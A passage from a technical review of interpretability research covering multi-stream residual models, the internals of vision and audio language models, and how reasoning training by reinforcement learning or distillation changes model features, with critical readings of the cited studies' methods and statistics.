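x̄ₗ₊₁ = x̄ₗ + pₗ F(H_pre Xₗ)

where pₗ is the average entry of H_post. This is the familiar additive equation with a scaling factor. If the model weights its streams equally when it combines them at the end, a logit lens on the average makes as much sense as it does in an ordinary transformer. If it learns unequal weights, the argument fails. Either way, the average can't show information held in the differences between streams. A vector v in one stream and −v in another cancel, but a layer that reads mainly from the first stream still receives v.

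Patching is simpler to adapt, because replacing all n streams at a position is the direct counterpart of replacing the single vector in a one-stream model. If a researcher patches only one stream, the patch may understate the importance of the information there, since other streams may hold a copy. The patch can also change how later layers mix the streams. This mixing changes smoothly, unlike a router's choice of experts, so derivative-based estimates of a patch's effect should lose less accuracy than they do in mixture-of-experts models.

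### Removing streams and putting them back

In March 2026, before DeepSeek-V4 came out, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, had no public model of this kind to study, so they trained their own with 781 million parameters and four streams. At a given layer, they set two streams, i and j, to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored stream i and measured again:

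Recovery = 1 − KL(only j removed) / KL(both removed)

If removing both streams causes a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. The mixing matrices were held fixed at their original values throughout, for the same reason one would hold a router's choices fixed. The table gives averages over layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
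|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Streams 0 and 2 are largely interchangeable, but streams 1 and 3 are not. Restoring stream 3 recovers 15.9 percentage points more than restoring stream 1, even though a standard similarity measure shows that the two arrange the same inputs in a similar way. A researcher who used only that measure would have treated both pairs as interchangeable.

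The high recovery rates do not prove that each stream holds most of the information. Setting half the streams to zero also makes the layers' inputs unusually small, and restoring any stream would partly correct that. Restoring a stream from an unrelated prompt would show how much of the recovery comes from size alone. Stream numbers are also arbitrary, so "stream 2" could have a different function in another model, or in the same model trained again.

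If a model uses its streams unevenly, they may come to resemble a single stream. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that both the signal and the interpretable features concentrate in a dominant stream. It also finds that after an early stage H_res often stays close to the identity matrix, which leaves each stream unchanged. With no mixing, each stream would be an ordinary sum of what the layers wrote to it. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift when streams were added to an existing one-billion-parameter model and only the connections were trained. Switching the mixing off improved the model's loss at every number of streams tested.

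The model that Peng and colleagues trained does not fit this pattern very well. Stream 1 is clearly the weakest, but no stream is much stronger than the other three. Researchers cannot count on a dominant stream in future models either. Alimaskina and colleagues also found that initializing the streams differently reduces the dominance and improves performance, so developers have good reason to adopt that change.

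### What carried over

Most general principles and methods still apply to models with recurrent layers. Features are still directions in a residual stream, and probes, steering and sparse autoencoders work with little change. Patching also works, but it has to include the recurrent state and sometimes several layers at once. Findings about algorithms carried over even though the components that implement them differ. Mamba, for example, performs induction by storing and looking up pairs, but has none of the heads that do this in a transformer. A description of what the heads in GPT-2 small accomplish is therefore still a good guide to what to look for in Mamba, even though a catalogue of the heads themselves is useless there.

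Existing methods transfer to models with multiple residual streams better than existing findings do. Patching still works if it replaces all the streams together. Each layer still reads one vector and writes one vector, so probes and sparse autoencoders can be applied to those vectors. It is much less certain whether known mechanisms reappear. Peng and colleagues could not repeat the usual test of factual recall because their model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 facts. DeepSeek-V4 can recall far more facts and would be a better model to test, but its other changes would make it harder to attribute any difference to the streams.

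## Images and sound as inputs

The changes described so far leave the input as text, but leading models now also accept images, and some accept sound. These models still have a residual stream and an output layer that scores a vocabulary of tokens. But an image can fill hundreds of positions in the stream, and none of them corresponds to a word.

### Two routes into a language model

The usual route joins a separate encoder to a finished language model. LLaVA 1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, works this way, and Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, set out the steps. The software crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions, turns patch i into a vector vᵢ. A small *adapter* network A then converts that vector to the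 width of the language model's residual stream:

pᵢ = A(vᵢ)

The language model receives p₁ to p₅₇₆, followed by the ordinary vectors for the words of the question. Some developers train only the adapter and leave the language model unchanged.

The other route is *native* multimodal training, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines as training a single model from scratch on data that mixes images and text. Image patches still enter the model as vectors that don't match any token in its vocabulary, and the training loss includes only prediction errors on text tokens.

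*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL among the models that join an encoder to a text model, and Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among those that learned from images from the beginning. Gemma 3 combines the two approaches. It has a separate encoder and an adapter, but its language part learned from images during pretraining, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues point out in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of how their current models take in images.

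### Patching with an image

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. With text, a researcher can swap one name for another and leave every other token in place. In a made-up example with images, the first input is a photograph of a red mug with the question "What colour is the mug?", and the second is the same except that the mug has been edited to look green. The researcher measures the logit of "red" minus the logit of "green", which is +4 for the original and −4 for the edited version. The researcher then runs the model on the edited photograph and, at layer 10, copies in activations from the original run.

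| Activations copied at layer 10 | Logit gap | Share of the difference restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 0% |
| One mug patch | −3.8 | 2.5% |
| All 12 mug patches | −1.0 | 37.5% |
| Mug patches and their neighbours (33) | +2.0 | 75% |
| All 576 patches | +3.6 | 95% |

Patching one position at a time would reveal almost nothing. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, restoring a single state at the end of the subject's name recovered nearly half of the lost probability. In the last row, 5% is still missing because some information about the colour has already moved to the positions of the question's words by layer 10.

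Objects also have to be in the same positions in both photographs. If the mug stood somewhere else in the second one, a given patch might show mug in one run and table in the other, and copying it could add a second mug instead of changing the colour of the first. Even if only the mug's colour differs, all 576 vectors that reach the language model may differ between runs, because every patch in CLIP attends to every other patch. In a text prompt, by contrast, the tokens before the changed word have identical activations in both runs at every layer.

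For this reason, many researchers remove information instead of replacing it. Neo and colleagues substitute an average visual vector, and *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) substitutes silence for a recording. Such inputs are easy to make but less precise, because blanking out the mug removes information about both its colour and its presence.

### Where an object's information sits

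Information about an object might stay in the patches that cover it, or it might collect in *register tokens*, a few background patches with unusually large vectors, which earlier work had linked to global properties of an image. Neo and colleagues tested both ideas in LLaVA 1.5 and the related LLaVA-Phi. They used simple photographs with a small target object. To exclude photographs where the model could guess the object from its surroundings, they kept only those in which the model stopped identifying the object once it was covered with noise. They then replaced selected visual vectors with the average vector and asked the model for a description. The table shows how often the object disappeared from the description.

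| Vectors replaced | Average number (LLaVA 1.5) | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | 12.6 | 33% | 47% |
| Object patches and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 83% |
| Patches with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 61% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 9% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 8% |

Apart from the random baseline, the LLaVA 1.5 percentages are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that they come from only 39 images. The LLaVA-Phi percentages are spaced much more finely, so they probably come from a larger sample. Both sets of results show that information about a small object stays close to its place in the picture, with some spillover into adjacent patches, probably because the encoder mixes them. Researchers can therefore apply activation patching to a region of the image instead of a single token, as they would have done before.

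To find out how this information reaches the answer, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's region to the last position in LLaVA 1.5. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its normal level. This resembles factual recall, where information also moves to the end of the prompt in late layers. Blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy only to 67% of normal, so much of the information must travel indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

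### Reading a patch in words

The logit lens makes sense at text positions because training pushes the activation there towards the next token. Training doesn't do this directly at image positions, so Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked there. At the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the patches on an object decoded to the object's name in LLaVA 1.5, but only 6.5% did in Qwen2-VL-2B. The best layers were late, around layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA 1.5 and 25 of 29 in Qwen2-VL-2B.

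Later studies found the same delay. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that patches showing a plate decode to nothing useful in LLaVA's early layers, but to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches in late layers often decode to commas and articles. After the researchers removed a component that the activations share with text, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

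In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that the logit lens is mostly at fault. Their method compares a patch's activation with stored activations from eight layers of the same language model and returns the nearest matches. The stored activations are for words in about three million image captions. Because the words come from whole captions, a match can be "clocks" as it occurs in "stone tower with gold clocks". They also tested images of printed words. For a patch showing "couch", their method returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word.

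Across 15 models and all the layers studied, their method found an interpretable description for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input vocabulary. The standard was generous, because GPT-5 judged the descriptions and passed a patch if any of five words fitted it, even loosely or by naming something elsewhere in the picture. Since all the candidate words come from captions, some would fit by luck. These problems affect the gap between the methods less, because GPT-5 judged all three.

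Two large models initially scored only 33 to 35%. In November 2026 the researchers traced this to a few stored activations that were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension fixed the problem, and the scores were then roughly 50 to 80% in every layer.

Krojer and colleagues also found a reason why the older methods do badly. Visual vectors entering the language model tend to resemble text activations from around layers 8 to 16, rather than the vectors words start with. This happened even with DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text. The adapter seems to deliver each patch at a stage that a word reaches only after several layers. A researcher who compares an image with a text at the same layer may therefore be comparing different stages of processing.

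### Separate circuits for the same task

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same circuit for a task when the information comes as an image instead of text. They built text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and sentiment. In the counting task, the model counts bananas in either a list of words or a picture. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

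They fitted all prompts to a template so that each position always had the same role, then paired each prompt with a random one that had a different answer. Next, they scored every attention head and feed-forward neuron by attribution patching. All three models are dense, so jumps in routing do not distort the estimates. The circuit was the smallest set of top-scoring components that reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance.

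The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, corrected for chance. It averaged 18%. It was close to zero at the positions holding the image or the text to be analysed, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The 12% is surprisingly low, because the question has the same words in both versions.

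When two circuits partly overlap, their score is lower than the percentage of components they share. For example, two circuits of equal size that share 31% of their components score 18% before the correction for chance. The image circuits also contained more components, which lowers the highest possible score.

The researchers then swapped parts between the image and text circuits. Each circuit worked nearly as well with the other's components at the question or the last position. Swapping in the other's components for processing the image or text itself worked no better than swapping in random ones. So the two circuits process their inputs differently and then do much the same work with different components, as Mamba and transformers do for induction.

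Another explanation is that the model has several interchangeable components for the later steps, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and that the search found different ones each time. Comparing two text versions of the same task would show how much overlap to expect without any image.

Models usually did worse on the image version than on the text version. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that the activations for an image come to resemble those for the matching text only in later layers, after information from the image has passed to the question's tokens. They ran the model once, recorded the image's activations in later layers, and inserted them into earlier layers in a second run. This *back-patching* raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gain varied from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 for sentiment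 in Pixtral. Using the best pair of layers for each case may have inflated these gains. But similar back-patching on text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

A difference in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that images already resemble processed text when they enter the model. They compared images with text across layers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues compared the two at the same layer. An image activation that resembles layer-8 text would look poorly aligned with layer-0 text. Back-patching also shows that images still benefit from more processing before the model uses them to answer the question.

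### Dictionaries before and after multimodal training

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for features that change when a text model learns to use images. They studied three multimodal models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B. For each, they took an existing sparse autoencoder for the text model and continued training it on the multimodal model's activations, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Entry j in the new dictionary started as entry j in the old one, so they could measure how far its direction d had turned:

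cⱼ = cos(dⱼ before, dⱼ after)

A feature counted as "adapted" if it was in the quarter that had turned the most and also responded to visual input. About 5% of features in the Llama-based model met both conditions, compared with 20% in the Gemma-based one and 13% in the Qwen-based one. These figures do not measure how much multimodal training changes a model, because the first condition always selects a quarter of the features, however little they turned.

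Removing features provides better evidence. The researchers deleted one feature's direction at a time from every layer, but only at text positions. In PaliGemma 2, the Gemma-based model, deleting one of the ten strongest spatial features reduced accuracy on spatial questions by 12.3 points on average and hardly affected accuracy on general image questions. Deleting random features reduced accuracy by 0.5 points. The researchers tested each feature on the examples that activated it most, so the effect on ordinary spatial questions would probably be smaller.

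They repeated the deletions in a version of PaliGemma 2 from before instruction tuning, where the same ten features had an average effect of about 3 points. Deleting the "right side of" feature had an effect of 2 points before tuning and 31 after. Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal training instead of inheriting them from the text model. But the earlier version already had the image encoder and adapter, so the comparison isolates the effect of instruction tuning, not of first introducing images. The researchers also chose the features with the largest effects in the final model, so those features would tend to look weaker in any other version.

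The old dictionaries were valuable starting points. The researchers also trained a dictionary from scratch on the Llama-based model. It had no earlier version to compare with, so they selected the features most strongly associated with spatial questions. The top ten were active on every example, and deleting them changed nothing. The selection rule partly explains this result, but *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that dictionaries with random starting values performed worst.

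### Directions from text that work on images

Some features learned from text also respond to images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that a direction can represent the same thing in text and images. However, the features were chosen because they were easy to interpret, so they don't show how many others behave this way.

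Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether such directions also affect a model's output. They took a direction for "red", learned entirely from text, from a dictionary for the text model Gemma 2 9B. They multiplied it by a strength α and added it to the image positions at layer 20 of the matching PaliGemma 2 model, which was given a plain yellow-orange image. As α increased, the model's preferred colour word changed first to "orange", which peaked at α = 50, and then to "red" above 75.

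They then used short sentences to make steering vectors for spatial relations and counting, and applied the vectors to three multimodal models. The largest gains were 7.3 points on spatial questions and 3.3 on counting. All the scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so a gain of 7.3 points would be 11 questions. These gains are also the best of many combinations of model, method and position, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than the fact that the vectors transfer.

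*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) found that vectors from the original text model can work better than vectors from the multimodal model itself. Each vector was the average change in a model's activations at an answer when written reasoning came before it. Across six benchmarks, vectors from the text model raised Qwen2.5-VL's average score from 66.6 to 68.3, while vectors from Qwen2.5-VL itself raised it to 67.5. InternVL2.5's score rose from 67.8 to 69.0 with vectors from the text model and to 68.3 with its own. The differences between the two sources are small, but the text model's vectors did better in both cases.

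Multimodal training also changes the language model itself. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models before and after image training and found a change in how they link attributes such as colour to objects. A circuit found in the text model may therefore work differently after image training, even on text prompts. However, most of the retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B kept their function in Qwen3-VL-8B.

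### Sound

Researchers have applied most of the same tools to sound. *AudioLens* (2025) used the logit lens to follow properties of a sound through the layers, and *Beyond Transcription* (2025) adapted the lens, probes and patching to speech recognition. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion* points out that most such work still observes activations without changing them.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, in which an audio encoder feeds a 48-layer language model. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about recordings and used the lens at the audio positions to see which answer ranked highest. A likely-sounding answer could rank well whatever the recording, so they kept the written question the same and changed only the sound. In layers 17 to 38, after adjusting for unequal numbers of each answer,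 the right answer ranked highest for 40.0% of the real recordings, 32.2% of mismatched ones and 21.8% with silence. The mismatched recordings are the fairer comparison, because silence takes up fewer positions and so gives an answer fewer chances to rank high. Compared with them, the real recordings raise the rate by about eight percentage points.

The researchers then took ten recordings that the model got right with the sound and wrong without it. Restoring the activations at the audio positions corrected all ten answers in the early layers, nine in the middle layers and none in the last fifth of the layers. By the last layers, the useful information had moved elsewhere. Restoring the activations at the text positions in the middle layers also corrected nine. Qwen3-Omni has mixture-of-experts layers, so some of these effects may have come through changes in routing. The lens test, though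 not the patching, gave a similar result in the dense model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

The relevant concept could be read from only 4 to 30% of audio positions, so averaging over a recording would have hidden it. In one recording about a president who resigned, adjacent positions decoded to "water" and "gate", and others to "scandal" and "Nixon", although the model's transcription was garbled. Fan and colleagues describe this as a hidden chain of inference, but they acknowledge that the speaker may simply have said "Watergate". The garbled transcription doesn't rule that out.

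Sound also raises questions that text does not. One is why models represent *prosody*, the rhythm and intonation of speech, but make little use of it. Circuits found in text-only models could not have shown researchers where to look for an answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied the question with sparse autoencoders and a form of attribution patching.

### Models trained on images from the start

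Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were first trained on text alone. An adapter has to produce vectors that an existing language model can use, so it is not very surprising that patches resemble words or that text-derived directions affect them. A model trained on images and text together from the start doesn't have this constraint, so it may represent images in a less word-like way. It may also develop more features that it uses for both, since it wasn't trained on either one alone first.

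In the clearest test so far, *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial input. When the model learned one kind first and a projector added the other later, the first kind had more influence on in-context learning because the induction circuit had formed around it. When the model learned both together from scratch, the second kind had more influence. In the joint experiment, the labels came directly after the second kind, and the researchers think this layout helps determine which kind dominates. The reversal shows that the order of training can determine which input a circuit depends on, but because the layout may also matter, it doesn't show what joint training would do in a large model.

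Gemma 3 provides some evidence at a realistic size. Its language model learned from images during pretraining, and Nikankin and colleagues still found largely separate circuits for images and text. But its images pass through a separate encoder, so it doesn't represent every native design. Adapter-based models also differ from one another. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports that images and text merge gradually and late in LLaVA, but in Qwen3-VL they merge early, partly separate again and recombine near the end.

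Some methods cannot be used unchanged on native models because they rely on a text-only version of the model. Gan and colleagues took their steering vectors from such a version, and Batra and colleagues needed a dictionary from one. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini have no text-only version if they were trained on images from the beginning. Templeton and colleagues' approach doesn't need one, because a researcher can train a dictionary on any model's text activations and then run the model on pictures. Krojer and colleagues' method needs only captions and access to the activations, but they have left native models to future work.

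## What reinforcement learning for reasoning changes inside a model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changes a model's weights but not its parts or what it reads, unlike mixture-of-experts layers, restricted attention and image inputs. Developers start with a *base model*, which has been pretrained but not trained further, and adjust its weights until it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The result is a *reasoning model*. It has the same layers and residual stream as the base model, so probes, patching and dictionaries can still be applied. But findings about the base model may not hold for the reasoning model, because a circuit that researchers traced may work differently after the training or may have new circuits beside it.

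### Two ways to make a reasoning model

This kind of reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers software can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a program with tests. The model writes several answers to each question, and the software gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), answer i then gets the score

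Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

and training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer in proportion to that score. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Training can therefore reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally.

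*Distillation* trains a model by imitation on text written by another model. It minimises

−Σ log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the teacher's tokens. The student gets a target at every token, including for steps that it would never have taken itself.

Many studies of "reasoning models" examine distilled ones. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's text. These R1-Distill models have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so they are much easier to study than R1. But a finding about R1-Distill-Llama-8B is evidence about the effects of imitation, which may differ from those of reinforcement learning.

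The question of whether reinforcement learning builds new internal mechanisms or reuses those of the base model may not have a single answer. A mechanism needs features that hold information, connections that act on those features, and conditions that trigger it. Training could change the connections and triggering conditions without changing the features.

### A base model that borrows a reasoning model's judgement

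In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a base model perform as well as a reasoning model without changing the base model's weights.

The researchers first listed the kinds of step that reasoning models take. They collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning on exam questions, averaged the activations over each sentence and trained sparse autoencoders on the averages. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of features, but these had between 5 and 50, so each feature had to cover a broad category of sentence. A language model named the categories from examples. Between 10 and 20 categories, such as checking a result or changing approach, described the sentences reasonably well.

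Next, they looked for a steering vector in the base model for each category. They gave the base model the text leading up to a sentence of that category and added a vector about a third of the way through the layers. They optimised this vector to make the reasoning model's sentence more probable and the base model's own continuation less probable. They also trained one general vector on random stretches of reasoning text, to capture habits such as writing in the first person.

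Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid in which the base model does the writing. At each token, the reasoning model reads the text so far, and its dictionary identifies the most active category. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's activations at several strengths, then keeps the resulting token that the reasoning model considers most probable. The researchers scored the hybrid by how much of the difference in accuracy it closed:

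gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B steered by QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4%, QwQ scored 86.4%, and the hybrid of the two scored 84.4%. Steering only 12% of tokens therefore closed 91% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that base models already have most of the skills, and that further training mainly teaches them when to use each one.

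The four distilled models gave more mixed results. On MATH500, the hybrids with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered 57 to 58% of the gap, while the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 17.7% and the one with R1-Distill-Llama-8B only 3.5%. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less clean steering directions. They also suggest that distillation, like reinforcement learning, may mainly teach a model when to use its skills, but the evidence for this is weaker than the QwQ evidence for reinforcement learning.

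The study included only one model trained by reinforcement learning, so it can't establish whether reinforcement learning refines what a model already does while imitation brings in habits from elsewhere. QwQ and the largest distilled model share a base, and the difference between QwQ's 91% and the distilled model's 57% would fit that explanation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the order was reversed, with 58% for QwQ and 82% for the distilled model. But the gaps there were only two to four points, so a handful of problems could change the order.

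### Does the hybrid isolate timing?

The researchers tested the parts of the hybrid separately on Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ.

| What steers the base model | Accuracy on MATH500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and a category picked at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and the category QwQ indicates | 84.4% | 91% |

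The general vector alone recovers more than half of the gap, with no judgement about when to do what. It may make the base model write longer, more careful answers, or just finish them in the expected format. Picking the right category adds 6.6 points over picking one at random, or about 33 problems if the test used all 500. This is a real contribution, but less than half of the total. The same base model also scored 59.4% in another row of the paper's results, so differences of a few points call for some caution.

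A bigger problem is that the reasoning model picks the winning token from several candidates, as well as choosing when to steer. Venhoff and colleagues are right that about 15 vectors can't contain enough information to determine the answers to hundreds of different problems, but the selection adds information at every steered token. With eight candidates, each selection supplies up to three bits, so a 1,000-token answer with 120 steered tokens would receive up to 360 bits of guidance from a model that can solve the problem.

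The control with random vectors partly addresses this objection, since selecting among randomly perturbed candidates added almost nothing. However, the random vectors had a length of one. If the trained vectors were much longer, the random ones may rarely have changed the token. A stronger control would have the reasoning model select among several ordinary samples from the base model.

The hybrid therefore gives good evidence that base models can carry out more of the reasoning than their own scores suggest, but weaker evidence that timing is all they lack. The test conditions also favour the hybrid, because the tasks are mathematical and the only pair with reinforcement learning uses a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. That model solves 92.6% of grade-school maths problems before any reasoning training, compared with 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A weaker base model may have fewer reasoning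 abilities to reuse.

### A signal that only the trained model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, concentrated on backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write out its reasoning on 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed

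v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

at layer 10. "Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so v should capture something that leads to backtracking and not just the word "Wait". The logit lens supported this, because v did not directly promote "wait" or "but".

Adding v to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations worked about as well and pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74). Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

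So the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking. Training seems to have reused an existing feature and changed its downstream effects.

Venhoff and colleagues did steer base models into reasoning behaviours, but they used vectors optimised for that effect. Ward and colleagues used a difference of averages, and the failure of one such vector does not show that the base model can't backtrack. Ward and colleagues' measure also counts only two words, so a base model that reconsidered with "actually, no" would have scored zero.

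The direction is active through much of the text and works poorly as a probe, so it is not a switch for backtracking either. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. They studied only one model, which learned by imitation, so their results don't show whether a model trained by reinforcement learning uses the same direction.

### Counting new features

Crosscoders seem well suited to the question, since they can estimate how strongly each model uses a feature. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) started with two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained two versions of each on the same questions, one by imitating a teacher's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. This is a cleaner comparison than one between finished models from different developers. They then trained a crosscoder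 on each base model together with its two trained versions.

For each feature, they measured what share of its total strength belonged to each model. If dₘ is the feature's direction in model m, that model's share is

shareₘ = ‖dₘ‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_imitation‖ + ‖d_RL‖)

A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third in each, and a feature found in only one model has a share of 1 in that model. Imitation produced many features with a high share in the imitating model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, although it improved results more. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with imitation and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning.

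The crosscoder's training objective can make shared features look exclusive, however. It includes a penalty proportional to the length of a feature's direction in each model. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the trained one, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. For the base model, the crosscoder picks the length b that minimises

(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b

If b is at least zero, the minimum is at b = 0. The same calculation gives a length of 0.7 for the trained model. The crosscoder therefore assigns the feature entirely to the trained model, although the base model has it at almost a third of the strength.

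*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues that documents such artefacts, and avoids the penalty by using a crosscoder that limits the number of active features. The artefact should weaken Shi and colleagues' conclusion about imitation more than their conclusion about reinforcement learning. It creates false exclusive features, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning produced so few. But many of the "new" features from imitation may be old ones that training made much stronger.

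Yu and colleagues studied *on-policy distillation*, which lies between the two kinds of training. The student writes the text, as in reinforcement learning, and a teacher scores every token. In one comparison, the teacher was a version of the student after reinforcement learning. Using the crosscoder, they found no feature that belonged mainly to this teacher. With each of three teachers, they also found no feature that belonged mainly to the trained student, and at least 98% of frequently used features became active at a rate within 20% of their rate before training.

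Features for words that steer an argument, such as "wait" and "so", made up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that changed most when the student learned from the teacher with reinforcement learning. The "wait" feature was active 35% less often in the trained student than in the original student, and 34% less often in the teacher. The training seems to have changed when the model uses reasoning steps it already had, much as Venhoff and colleagues proposed.

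Imitation added no features in Yu and colleagues' experiments either. When they trained a student on its teacher's own text before on-policy distillation, every feature remained about equally strong in both versions. They attribute their disagreement with Shi and colleagues to the training text, which came from a separate, stronger model in the earlier study. But the two studies also used different kinds of crosscoder, so either difference could be responsible. Running Yu and colleagues' kind of crosscoder on Shi and colleagues' models would help settle which.

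Removing the penalty can make features less reproducible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in ordinary sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% of the 50 most important features recurred across training runs with a penalty of this general kind, but only 33% did with the design that limits active features. Yu and colleagues also studied a single middle layer in student models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, so they could have missed rare features or features in other layers.

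The same caution applies to an earlier crosscoder for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) ranked 32,768 features by their estimated effect on the probability of "wait". Surprisingly many of the features that lowered this probability most appeared to belong only to the distilled model, which suggests that learning when to stop reconsidering matters as well as learning to reconsider. Troitskii and colleagues warn that the labels for which model a feature belongs to are imperfect, because their crosscoder used the penalty.

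### Do a few features make reinforcement learning generalise?

Shi and colleagues also tried to explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics improved answers to questions about science and common sense. They took the questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model on all five test sets. They found 50 such features in the Qwen3 model and 16 in Qwen2.5. Switching these features off in the trained models made 14 to 46% of their correct answers to those questions wrong, and forcing them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56% of the wrong answers.

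These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested only questions that the base model had failed, so no intervention could lower its score. Most of these questions have four options, and on those a model that dropped its wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time. The average gain across the ten tests was 31%. To show that these particular features matter, an experiment would need to force the same number of random features to the same value for comparison, and to include questions that the base model had answered correctly.

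The features may also have more to do with answering than with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is chance level for five-option questions. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 50.5%. The training seems more likely to have taught the model to answer using common-sense knowledge it already had than to have added that knowledge.

Shi and colleagues also report that the new features from imitation stabilize early in training, while the most distinctive features from reinforcement learning keep changing. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 most model-specific features. But if reinforcement learning adds very few such features, the highest-ranked ones are nearly tied, and small differences between crosscoders could change which features make the top 50.

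### Better play from the same information

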